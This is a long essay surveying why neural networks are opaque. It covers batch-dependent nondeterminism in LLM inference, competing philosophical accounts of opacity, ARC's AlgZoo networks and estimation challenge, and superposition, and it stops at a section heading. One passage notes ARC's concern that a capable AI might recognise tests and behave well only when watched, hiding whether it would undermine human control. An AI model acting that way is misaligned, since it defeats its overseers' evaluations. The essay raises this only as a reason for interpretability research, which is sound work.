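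The totals depend on the order, but that alone doesn't explain why the order would change between two identical requests. A common explanation was that a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models, splits a sum among many cores, and the total depends on which core finishes first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) offered a version of this explanation, which the lab quotes and rejects as incomplete. When its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results matched to the last bit. They also found that a language model's forward pass almost never uses the operation that would make the order depend on which core finishes first.

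They found that a user's answers varied because of other users' requests. A server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the software divides up each sum. A user's numbers are therefore added in a different order when the server is busy than when it is quiet. The server is deterministic, because the same set of requests would produce the same answers again, but no user can see or control what everyone else is asking. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from a team that maintains widely used software for running models, also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem.

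The lab tested its explanation by rewriting the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 texts then came out identical. This is good evidence for the explanation, since removing the suspected cause removed the effect. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten software took 42 seconds for a job that the standard version finished in 26.

Tiny rounding errors can change a language model's output because the two most likely next tokens often have nearly equal probabilities. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the runs continue from different text and their outputs diverge. Over 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a set of competition problems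 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. This is the largest figure in their table, where most of the others are below 3, and it comes from a short test on which a few answers change the score a lot. Using 32-bit numbers instead of bfloat16 eliminated the variation on that test.

Changing the chip can have the same effect as changing the batch. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of additions in the layers that do most of the arithmetic. Those layers then gave results that matched bit for bit on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, for all seven calculation sizes tested. With the method Yuan's group had proposed, none of the seven sizes gave matching results on all three generations. Other steps, such as attention (which combines information from different tokens), still ran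 on ordinary software that may differ from chip to chip.

Their paper also reports that the date caused some of the apparent disagreement between chips. The standard prompt template for one Llama model inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave the model a different prompt. This affected as many as 37.6% of the prompts in one comparison that would otherwise have shown no disagreement. An engineer who trusted the official description of the experiment ("same model, same prompt") would have blamed the hardware.

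This case illustrates Creel's claim that run transparency is separate from functional and structural transparency. The lab can explain why 8 of the 1,000 texts left out Queens. A change in batch size changed the order of addition, which was enough to reverse the model's choice between two phrases with nearly equal scores. This fully explains the run causally, but not why the two phrases scored so closely at that point, or how the model stores facts about Feynman's birthplace. A full account of how it stores those facts would not have revealed the batch size either.

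### Which gaps look permanent

Of the three, run opacity is plainly relative. Engineers can record the batch, the hardware and the exact prompt, or fix the order of the sums, though this slows the system. A run that nobody recorded can be lost for good. If a company kept no log of which requests shared a batch last March, no one may ever be able to explain a particular answer from that month. But the cause would be the missing record, and even a superhuman investigator might be unable to explain the answer without it.

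Structural opacity is harder to classify because the term has more than one sense. In Creel's weaker sense, a large open-weight model has hardly any, although following its wiring takes a machine. In the stronger sense, structural opacity will last at least as long as functional opacity. If somebody did find the algorithm, matching it to billions of weights would be long and tedious, but software can do that work and people can check samples of it. Structural opacity therefore adds labour but probably no separate barrier.

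Duede argues that people can't know which algorithm a deep network carries out "precisely because the algorithm is developed autonomously during training". But the algorithm in ARC's small trained network developed in the same way, so autonomous development explains only why people have to work to find the algorithm.

Creel briefly gives a better reason for pessimism. She thinks some opacity is "ineliminable" because the factors that influence a machine's classifications differ in kind from what people count as reasons. A doctor looks for three or four symptoms, for example, while the system weighs thousands of factors that aren't symptoms. If this mismatch held at every level of description, tracing the system's workings would never produce rules that a person could use. But Creel shows only that the machine's factors don't match the reasons people already find natural. People have learned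 to reason with unnatural ideas such as quantum mechanics, so with training they might learn to use the machine's factors too. The three definitions don't settle whether they could.

| Form | Ten-weight network | Large model with open weights | Does the gap look essential or relative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional: which algorithm | Known: subtract and check the sign | Known only as arithmetic; the high-level rules are missing | Undecided; that the network taught itself is not enough to make it essential |
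| Structural: how the parts bring it about | Known, weight by weight | Wiring known; the role of most parts unknown | Depends on the functional gap, plus work that machines could share |
| Run: what happened this time | Known, if someone checks the rounding | Known when engineers log or fix the batch, chip and prompt | Relative, apart from runs that nobody recorded |

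## Which property of a network makes it opaque

Whether people can ever find the algorithm inside a large network may depend on what makes it hard to find. Duede and Davey attribute this difficulty to a combination of the huge number of dimensions, the non-linearity, and a training process that sets the weights automatically and partly at random. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* notes that philosophers still disagree about which features are enough to make a network opaque. The answer has practical consequences. For example, some researchers build networks whose weights can take only two values, which would make the networks easier to understand only if continuous values were part of the problem.

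Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, examined five possible sources of opacity separately: size, continuity, non-linearity, instrumentality (using internal quantities that have no assigned meaning) and incrementality (learning from the data a little at a time).

### Two questions about one network

Søgaard calls a network inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say, in general, why it gives the outputs it does, and training-opaque when they cannot say how the training data produced its weights.

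He compares the distinction to two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis. The doctor can point to evidence in the case at hand, such as a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or draw on past experience and say that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer.

Both kinds of opacity are forms of what Creel would call functional opacity. Neither definition specifies a time or which tools the experts may use, so a network could be inference-opaque today but only relatively opaque.

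### Adding one property at a time

To find what causes opacity, Søgaard starts with a model that everyone considers transparent and adds one property. If the model becomes opaque, that property is sufficient for opacity. The more obvious test, removing a property from an opaque network to see whether it becomes transparent, fails if opacity has two causes. Similarly, a book with a difficult subject and very long sentences is still hard to read after an editor shortens the sentences.

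He starts with two models. One is a small decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. His example sorts coloured shapes, with red cylinders and blue boxes in one class and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. The other model is Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier that counts how often each feature occurs in each class and treats the features as separate pieces of evidence. People can build small versions of both by hand, and the order in which they look at the data makes no difference.

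**Size.** Søgaard concludes that size is sufficient for inference-opacity. Suppose a Naive Bayes model judges whether film reviews are positive. If a short review contains four positive words and two negative ones, someone can roughly explain the verdict by saying that the four outweigh the two. As reviews get longer, they contain more relevant words than anyone can hold in short-term memory. A decision tree with a million nested questions would be too large to follow for the same reason. Size isn't sufficient for training-opacity, because each number in even an enormous Naive Bayes model is a frequency that someone could work out from the data.

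**Continuity** is not sufficient for either kind of opacity. Some writers think that people reason better with discrete categories than with continuous quantities, but people can easily follow Naive Bayes, which works with probabilities, and a decision tree that asks whether someone is over 15 years old.

**Non-linearity.** The tree that sorts coloured shapes is non-linear but easy to understand. Søgaard also chains together two functions that change their behaviour at a threshold, somewhat as a ReLU does. The first gives 3*x* + 4 if *x* is above 30, and otherwise *x*. The second takes that result, *y*, and gives 4*y* + 3 if *y* is above 15, and otherwise *y*. A little algebra shows that the chain gives *x* up to 15, 4*x* + 3 from there up to 30, and 12*x* + 19 above 30. A long chain would be much harder to follow, but Søgaard attributes that to its size rather than its non-linearity.

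**Instrumentality.** Nobody chooses in advance what the neurons in the middle of a network stand for. Søgaard replies that people use compound quantities all the time. Mass is the product of volume and density, and using it doesn't make a small decision tree opaque. A combination of thousands of inputs would be hard to understand, but again because of the number of inputs.

**Incrementality.** Networks learn from small batches of data, one after another, and the final weights can depend on the order. Suppose a new network's random starting weights happen to match exactly those of a network that took months to train. The two networks are equally hard to understand, although one has no training history. So training history makes no difference to inference-opacity, which counts against Duede and Davey's inclusion of the training process among the causes. But it does affect training-opacity.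 Even in a network with two weights, millions of examples may have changed each weight, in an order that nobody recorded. Søgaard adds that some incremental methods for building decision trees reach the same tree whatever the order, so the cause of training-opacity is sensitivity to order.

### Opacity by degrees

If inference-opacity comes from size, there is no sharp line between transparent and opaque models, and the opacity is not peculiar to neural networks. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, reaches a similar view by studying models that people consider easy to interpret. He argues that among these, only small decision trees are easy to interpret, and that trees gradually become harder to interpret as they grow, so no exact cutoff for a small tree is needed. He adds that a small tree can be easy to grasp even if the data have thousands of variables, since readers can ignore any variable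 the tree doesn't use.

The number of parameters is a poor measure of a network's opacity. A balanced decision tree with a billion final answers needs only about 30 questions to reach any one of them, so a person could read the reasons for a particular answer in a minute. A language model of similar size uses nearly all its weights for every token. Some large models also have very short explanations. A tree that asks about 30 switches in turn and reports whether an odd number of them are on has more than a billion final answers. That one rule explains all of them, but an expert who read the tree question by question might never notice it.

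Size therefore makes a model opaque only if people have no shorter description of what it does. Søgaard's own remedy is to replace a large model with a smaller one that behaves in nearly the same way, which gives a shorter but less faithful description. The reduction has to be enormous. Researchers can sometimes remove 95% of a network's weights with little loss of performance, but a network that began with a million weights would still have 50,000.

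### Zerilli's difference in kind

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, denies that networks differ from other systems only in degree. He calls a system fathomable if it is simulatable in Lipton's sense, and intelligible if a person can inspect it, though perhaps not all at once. All technical systems are at least tractable, meaning they consist of well-defined calculations.

Zerilli classes a linear model with a vast number of inputs as intelligible but not fathomable, and thinks that only practical limits such as working memory make it hard to grasp. He classes deep networks, like human beings, as only tractable. He says a network's opacity is in a sense "in principle", because people can't disentangle the effects of so many interacting inputs.

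Søgaard has two objections. The first uses a simple rule that takes the probability from another model and returns "confident" if it is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. This rule isn't linear, so it would be unintelligible by Zerilli's criterion, which is absurd. The objection succeeds against linearity as the criterion. Zerilli himself doesn't apply that criterion consistently, since he lists random forests (large collections of decision trees) as intelligible although they aren't linear.

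The second objection is that programmers can generally turn a network into a decision tree. Søgaard argues that if networks are always unintelligible, then so are decision trees, and that only size can resolve this paradox. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) describes such a conversion for fully connected networks with functions like the ReLU. Each path through the tree corresponds to one pattern of neurons being on or off and ends in a linear equation. For example, a network with inputs *x* and *y* might add ReLU(*x* − *y*) to ReLU(*y* − *x*). The equivalent tree tests whether *x* is greater than *y*, and outputs *x* − *y* if it is and *y* − *x* if it is not.

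This conversion doesn't help Søgaard as much as he suggests, because the tree can be far larger than the network. Each neuron can double the number of on-off patterns, so a network with 300 neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The number that occur may be much smaller, but the tree for a large network would still be too big for anyone to read. Without the non-linear functions, the same 300 neurons would reduce to a single weighted sum for each output. Non-linearity prevents a large network from being simplified in this way, though it isn't sufficient for opacity.

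Räz's comparison of linear models and trees supports the same conclusion. Someone who knows how a linear model behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere, whereas a tree's behaviour in one region reveals nothing about the other regions. Zerilli's distinction therefore partly holds if it concerns whether people can understand a model's parts separately. Anyone can say what each parameter of a Naive Bayes model does and how changing one word would affect the evidence, even if the model has a billion parameters, but nobody can do this for a typical weight in a language model.

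But this doesn't make the opacity essential. Zerilli calls it "in principle" because untangling the inputs is "practically impossible", and what is practically impossible can change. If researchers found larger units inside a network that people could understand separately, the network would become intelligible in this revised sense.

### How it learned and what it learned

The philosopher Florian Boge also divides opacity into two kinds, and he thinks the second is new to deep learning. His h-opacity concerns *how* training changes a network in response to data, which he considers a matter of complexity, much like the opacity of a simulation. His w-opacity concerns *what* the network learned, meaning the patterns in the data that make its predictions succeed. He holds that simulations have no equivalent, because scientists begin a simulation with an idea of the thing they are simulating,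 whereas with a network they begin with data and leave the training to find the patterns.

His main example comes from particle physics. In 2014 Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson trained a deep network to pick out interesting collisions from simulated data. Physicists normally give such programs quantities they have worked out themselves, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. Other algorithms did much worse without these quantities, but the deep network did almost as well. The researchers concluded that it was finding the information in those quantities by itself.

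Boge argues that h-opacity and w-opacity are independent because researchers can reduce one without affecting the other. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek investigated what a network had learned, without having to follow its training, by removing information about particular physical quantities from its data. In one experiment, the network could still partly distinguish the new particle from the background without information about mass. When they also removed information about a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly off, it did no better than guessing.

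Søgaard replies that experts commonly find other learning algorithms inference-opaque too. If w-opacity is unique to deep networks, it must differ subtly from inference-opacity, though he doesn't try to say how. He also points to online random forests, which update their decision trees as new examples arrive. They too can be large and incremental and contain many quantities with no assigned meaning, yet people often call them transparent.

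This is a good reply to the claim of uniqueness, but Søgaard considers only the inner workings of a model, while Boge also wants to know what the learned patterns reveal about the world. Suppose that a tiny model multiplied density by volume, and its users had never heard of mass. They could see the multiplication and explain every output, but they might not know why that product was such a good predictor, and making the model smaller would not help them.

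### Training as a complex system

Søgaard's account of training-opacity depends partly on missing records. If developers logged every batch of data and its effect on the weights, the history would be accessible but overwhelming, and training-opacity would become another problem of size. He estimates that a summary would have to cover at least *m* × *n*² interactions for a network with *n* weights and *m* batches, which is 10¹⁸ for a million of each.

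Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, think that the difficulty goes deeper than records or human limits. They ask why people understand so little about the way weights change during training, for example why training sometimes fails to settle on a solution. They call this learning opacity and trace it to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature:

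- **Sensitivity to the starting point.** A simple equation that biologists use for population growth gives 0.530 after ten steps if it starts at 0.51, and 0.996 if it starts at 0.52. In networks, the method of choosing the random starting weights has a similar influence. Kaiming He and colleagues found a case in which two methods differed in only one setting, yet training succeeded with one and failed with the other.
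- **Feedback.** The change to each weight depends on the current values of all the others, and every change alters the next round of changes. Stein and Raidl compare this to predators and prey, whose numbers constantly affect each other.
- **Sensitivity to the training data.** Koh and Liang altered a single training image too slightly for anyone to see, and the retrained network changed its predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

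Stein and Raidl think nobody could remove these properties without fundamentally changing how such systems learn. They conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible", and that trying to reduce opacity in any way other than building interpretable systems from the start might be "a pipe dream".

This conclusion is stronger than Stein and Raidl's argument supports, because a property that makes a network opaque can be permanent even if the opacity is not. Nobody can stop the weather from being sensitive to small disturbances, but meteorologists understand much about how storms form. Stein and Raidl also concede that researchers are better placed with networks than with nature. Nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, whereas people who train a network can have the exact algorithm, data and starting weights. They usually can't foresee what a different choice would do, but better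 theory might make that possible. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for a coarser level of description, as scientists do with natural complex systems.

Even if learning opacity were permanent, people could still come to explain a trained network's answers. Stein and Raidl expect that understanding training would help people understand predictions, which seems likely. But the two problems are separate, as Søgaard shows with the example of a copy of a trained network that arises by chance.

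### "No small models are inference-opaque"

Søgaard tested the properties one at a time, so someone could object that networks are opaque because they have all five at once. He answers that many networks lack at least one of them. This answer is weak because the combination could still make networks that have all five opaque. His better answer is that he found no inference-opaque small model in the literature, whatever its other properties and however it was trained.

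He turns this into what he calls a "bold empirical hypothesis", that no small models are inference-opaque. This goes further than his test, which was meant to show only that a model becomes opaque if it is large enough. He admits that he can't prove size is the only sufficient cause, because he would have to rule out every other possible property. A single small network whose answers experts could not explain would refute the hypothesis, but people would first have to agree on what counts as small and what counts as an explanation.

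## When a network counts as fully understood

The 432-weight network from *AlgZoo* is a good test of Søgaard's hypothesis because several people have explained parts of it, but its makers still don't consider it understood. Whether it counts as understood depends on what an explanation has to achieve, and researchers have proposed standards ranging from lenient to very strict.

### What an explanation has to deliver

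The easiest standard to meet is predicting the network's answers, which doesn't require knowing how the network works. The 432-weight network finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time, so anyone who knows its task can predict 95.3% of its answers by finding that position themselves. Someone who runs a copy of the network can predict its mistakes too.

Correct answers don't reveal the method either. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks that all reach 100% accuracy, so their outputs alone can't distinguish them. The smallest set of components found to be enough for the task had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Part of this variation comes from the threshold for "enough", and in some networks the size of this set changed during training while accuracy stayed the same.

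Søgaard's standard is a short and faithful summary. He compares explaining a network to summarising a book: a half-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave out more than a full page does. The task is then to find the summary S of a network N that minimises

discrepancy(S, N) + λ × size(S)

where the discrepancy is how far the summary departs from the network, and λ is the price of length. A high λ favours short, rough summaries and a low λ favours long, accurate ones. Nothing in the formula fixes λ, so it can rank explanations but can't say when one is good enough. It also matters what the discrepancy compares. If it compares only outputs, a smaller network trained to copy a larger one can score well while working quite differently inside.

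Jason Gross and co-authors proposed a stricter standard in 2024, under which an explanation should yield a short proof that the network's accuracy is at least some figure. A network that reads ten numbers, each between 1 and 64, and finds the largest has 64¹⁰ possible inputs, about a billion billion. Running it on all of them would prove its exact accuracy but would not explain how it works. A much shorter proof must use some regularity in the weights, so the shorter the proof, the more of the network's structure the prover has found.

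A proof has to allow for the worst case, which can make its guarantee very weak. If a calculation ignores 100 errors of size 1, the proof must allow for all of them pointing the same way and adding up to 100, even though they typically add up to about 10 if their directions are unrelated.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a standard that accepts the second kind of reasoning. It counts a "mechanistic estimate" as an explanation. This is a figure for the network's accuracy deduced from its weights, without running the network on examples and counting the right answers. Even a very crude estimate counts, such as about 10% for a network that chooses between ten positions when nothing else is known about it. An early attempt (ARC, 2024) estimated the accuracy of a network that finds the largest of ten numbers, each with 64 possible values. It made 64 estimates, one for each value the largest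 number could take, and weighted them by how likely each value was.

### Error, computation and surprise

ARC has two ways of judging a mechanistic estimate. The first compares its squared error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat on a small network. The 432-weight network needs about 2,900 multiplications per input, so 10,000 random inputs take about 29 million, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second. The resulting accuracy estimate is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate has to do at least as well with the same 29 million multiplications.

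An estimate for one network might be right by luck, or because the person making it already knew the answer. The researchers therefore suggest adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, then measuring the estimation method's average error over many noisy versions.

The second measure, surprise accounting, totals surprise in bits. A fair coin landing heads is one bit of surprise, and 40 heads in a row, about one chance in a trillion, is 40 bits. An explanation adds bits to the total whenever it relies on a fact about the weights that could easily have been otherwise. Any surprise that remains after the explanation, such as an accuracy much higher than the estimate, adds more.

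ARC regards a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that went into choosing the network. If someone generates 1,024 random networks and keeps the best, a coincidence with a probability of 1 in 1,024, or 10 bits, is no surprise, because the search was large enough to find one. Training is a far more powerful search, so it can account for more coincidences.

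This definition is less exact than its arithmetic makes it look. Nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimisation a training run supplies, although the total can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure the surprise of an argument, since counting its length, the information it provides or the computation it needs can give different totals.

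### Forty bits for ten weights

The *AlgZoo* study, which ARC published in January 2026, applied both measures to three networks that find the second-largest number in a sequence:

| Numbers in the sequence | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy of a hand-built network for the same task | Estimate compared with sampling | Fully understood by surprise accounting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | 100% | Far better | Yes, at about 40 bits |
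| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | Roughly equal | More or less |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% | No adequate estimate | No |

The smallest of these is the trained network whose hand-set version compares two numbers by subtracting them. In the trained network, the second score minus the first is *pa* − *qb*, where *a* and *b* are the inputs and *p* and *q* are positive. The network would be perfect if *p* always equalled *q*. But the ReLUs switch on and off as the inputs change, so each of six wedge-shaped regions of the input plane has its own values of *p* and *q*.

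In four of the wedges, *p* and *q* differ, but the difference never changes the answer. The other two wedges contain the line where *a* equals *b*, and there *p* and *q* agree to about one part in 2,048. The network is wrong only when a pair of inputs falls between that line and the line where *pa* equals *qb*. This region spans about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two wedges, so the total is about 1/2,048 of a radian, or 1 part in 13,000 of a full circle. The test inputs come from a bell curve and are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the predicted error rate is also about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

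ARC counts the surprise of this explanation as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights, and for whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- 4 bits for which of *p* and *q* is larger in each of the four harmless wedges.
- 22 bits for the near-equality of *p* and *q* in the other two wedges, at 11 bits each, because 2,048 is 2¹¹.

The calculation leaves almost no surprise about the accuracy, so the total is about 40 bits. The researchers think this plausibly matches the optimisation that training supplied, since making *p* and *q* nearly equal probably took optimisation. At 32 bits each, the ten weights take up 320 bits, so 40 is well under the upper limit.

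This analysis checked every wedge, which wouldn't work for longer sequences. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, and a list of facts about all of them would soon take more bits than the weights. For the 32-weight network, the researchers reduced the number of checks by finding approximate symmetries, meaning parts of the network that behave almost like mirror images of one another. They produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, one requiring more computation than the other. They are less sure that they fully understand this network.

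### Where the explanation of 432 weights stops

With 432 weights, checking regions one at a time is hopeless, so the researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable job. Neurons 2 and 4 work as a pair. Neuron 2 holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Suppose the sequence begins 3, 9, 7:

| Latest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 |
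|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |

At each step, neuron 2 becomes the sum of the old values of neurons 2 and 4, which is the largest number before the latest. Neuron 4 subtracts that sum from the latest number, and its ReLU turns a negative result into zero. Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one. Neuron 6 holds the same gap but leaves the second-latest number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-latest.

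For this task, it helps to find the maximum of the sequence with one number left out. For the sequence 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 3 gives 9, leaving out the 9 gives 7, and leaving out the 7 gives 9. The odd one out is 7, which is the second-largest number, and it appears only when the largest number is left out. The researchers extended this idea to all ten positions and built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

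The hand-built network has 22 neurons, while the trained network has only 16. The hand-built network shows how a network could do the task, and it does better than the trained one, but the researchers couldn't match most of the trained neurons to its parts. In Søgaard's terms, it is a tidy summary that may not be faithful. The descriptions of the first five trained neurons are approximate, and small errors matter more as the neurons get more complicated. Most of the other eleven have many strong connections, which makes them harder to interpret separately. ARC concludes that it has "some understanding" of the trained network but no adequate estimate of its accuracy.

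The researchers argue that because language models can easily do tasks like these, fully understanding the tiny networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models. This seems right in their sense of full understanding. Someone who only wanted to know why a language model made one particular mistake might not need to fully understand the tiny networks first.

### The challenge and the replies

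ARC challenged others to estimate the accuracy of the 432-weight network as efficiently as sampling does, and said it would consider success a major research breakthrough. Two readers soon posted partial analyses.

The first reader to reply to ARC found that a simple formula describes what neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the previous step. It adds multiples of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, and the multiples depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounts for about 99% of the variation, though only about 95% in some subsets of the data. This fits the earlier account of three of these neurons, because a maximum that leaves out one number equals the largest number, or the second-largest if the largest is left out. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce the formula, and had not yet looked at ten of the neurons or worked out how the network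 keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

Martin Keane analyzed the whole network and found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the sequence. The position on the spiral encodes which number was second-largest, and a second, smaller signal encodes whether the largest number came before or after it. He later noticed that the pattern of active neurons is quite stable after a large number arrives, so he could replace many steps of the calculation with a single linear one. This linear step differs for each ordered pair of positions the two largest numbers can occupy, and a sequence of ten numbers has 90 such pairs.

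Keane's analysis became much simpler when he set every input except the largest two to zero. The network then got every answer right, so all its usual mistakes depend on the other eight numbers. An account of the simplified case therefore leaves out what someone would need to derive the 95.3% accuracy from the weights. Another commenter asked whether Keane could turn his argument into an estimate of the accuracy, and pointed out that he would have to deduce the correlations between quantities from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied that he was getting close, but what he posted describes how the network works and does not estimate its accuracy.

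Nobody seems to have met the challenge since. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on 31 August, Hilton (2026) still described the small models as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret" and proposed matching sampling as a more practical target than complete understanding. Jacob Hilton works at ARC, so he would probably have known of a solution.

The clearest progress is on untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple layered networks with random weights. Their method estimates a network's expected output by tracking statistics of the activations, such as averages and correlations, and calculating how each layer changes them. For a given accuracy, sampling needs more computation than the best version of the method by a factor proportional to the number of neurons in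 a layer, provided the layers are wide enough and the required accuracy is high enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method outperformed sampling, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited the public to improve on the method. It described a plan to start with random networks and then adapt the methods to each step of training. It also gave a safety reason for the work. A highly intelligent AI system might recognise a test and behave well, so running it on many inputs may not reveal whether it would ever undermine human control.

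The first phase of the contest used random networks with 32 layers, and sampling held up well. The best published entries ran the networks on carefully chosen inputs. A contestant who blogs as jamesrahenry reported one team's calculation that even a perfect version of the standard formulas would have come only about fifth. This evidence comes from contestants who chose to publish, and the same blogger's tests suggest that formulas do better on wider, shallower networks. The second phase uses such networks, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives a deadline of 17 October 2026. A win for formulas there would still leave the 432-weight network unexplained, because AIcrowd and ARC, which run the contest together, treat trained networks as a later and much harder goal.

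### Is the 432-weight network a counterexample?

The 432-weight network is small enough that its weights fit on a page, and a person doing one multiplication every ten seconds could process an input in about eight hours. The researchers had every weight and activation and put substantial effort into the network, yet they cannot explain most of its neurons. Keane found that disabling almost any part of the network badly damages its accuracy, so the unexplained neurons do contribute to its performance.

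Søgaard could reply that 432 interacting weights are far more than anyone can hold in short-term memory, so the network isn't small in the sense he meant. But 32 weights are also too many to hold in short-term memory, and people more or less understand the 32-weight network. If "small" just means small enough for people to understand, the hypothesis is true by definition.

His better defence is that ARC's test measures something other than opacity. If a small decision tree sorted film reviews by looking for a few words, everyone would call it transparent, but nobody could deduce its accuracy from the tree alone, because accuracy also depends on what people write in reviews. The test makes sense for *AlgZoo* only because the inputs are random numbers with a known distribution. The test also requires precision that people rarely expect of an explanation. A mechanic can understand an engine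 without being able to calculate from the drawings how often it will break down.

The test can also be too easy. A program that tracks millions of statistics could produce an accurate estimate without anyone being able to follow the reasons for it. ARC acknowledges this by calling its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". Passing the test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to be transparent to people.

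These are good reasons not to treat a failed estimate as proof of opacity, but they don't fully defend the hypothesis. The 432-weight network also fails to meet Søgaard's own, more lenient standard, because nobody has a short summary that matches how all sixteen neurons work together. Existing accounts either cover only a few neurons or leave out the inputs that cause the mistakes. If the hypothesis is about what experts can explain at present, this network is probably a counterexample.

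It is much weaker evidence that any opacity is essential. Few people have tried to explain the network, and two readers outside ARC's project made real progress. Nobody has ruled out a short explanation, and if someone found one, the network would no longer count against Søgaard.

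## Superposition: more features than neurons

Most neurons in ARC's 432-weight network are hard to interpret one at a time, and so are most neurons in large language models. In language models, the usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has neurons. Superposition is also the basis of a technical argument that the opacity of large networks is essential.

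### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The simplest way for a network to represent features would be to give each feature its own neuron. An image-recognition network might have one neuron for the colour red, one for left-facing curves and one for dog snouts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports that some neurons do match single features in this way, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron might respond to both cats and cars.

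A network can also spread each feature over several neurons, so that the feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, not to a single neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, traces the study of these distributed representations to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. Suppose that a cat adds (1, 1) to the activations of two neurons and a car adds (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both, so its activation alone is ambiguous. But anyone who knows the two directions can add the activations to measure the cat and subtract the second from the first to measure the car, so distributed representation on its own adds very little opacity.

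The cat and car directions are perpendicular, so neither affects the reading of the other. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for far more if they can overlap slightly. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random directions, this cosine is a sum of *d* small terms, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is about 1/√*d*, and the chance that its size exceeds ε is at most about 2e^(−*d*ε²/2).

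In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.01 in size. If someone picked ten billion directions at random, there would be less than a 2% chance that even one pair was more than about six degrees from perpendicular. So 10,000 neurons have room for only 10,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but for billions of nearly perpendicular ones.

### When overlapping pays

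Elhage and his co-authors built a toy model to find out when training produces superposition. Its input *x* is a list of *n* features, each of which is usually zero. The network squeezes this list into *m* numbers, fewer than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column *i* of the weight matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature *i*. The matrix Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the reading for feature *i* is the dot product of *h* and Wᵢ, plus a bias. Training minimizes the difference between *x′* and *x*, giving more weight to errors on more important features.

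Without the ReLU, it never pays to represent more features than there are dimensions. The quantity that training reduces is then roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. The first sum penalises features that the network leaves out, and the second penalises overlaps, or interference. Suppose two equally important features have to share one dimension. Leaving one out costs 1. Giving them opposite directions, +1 and −1, costs nothing in the first sum but 2 in the second.

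The ReLU changes this calculation. If only the first feature is active, the second gets a negative reading, which the ReLU correctly turns into zero. Errors occur only when both features are active and cancel out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calculates the expected error for two features that are each independently active with probability *p*. Leaving one out gives an error of *p*, while packing both in gives 2*p*², which is smaller whenever *p* is below one half. If each feature is active 1% of the time, packing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

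### Five features in two dimensions

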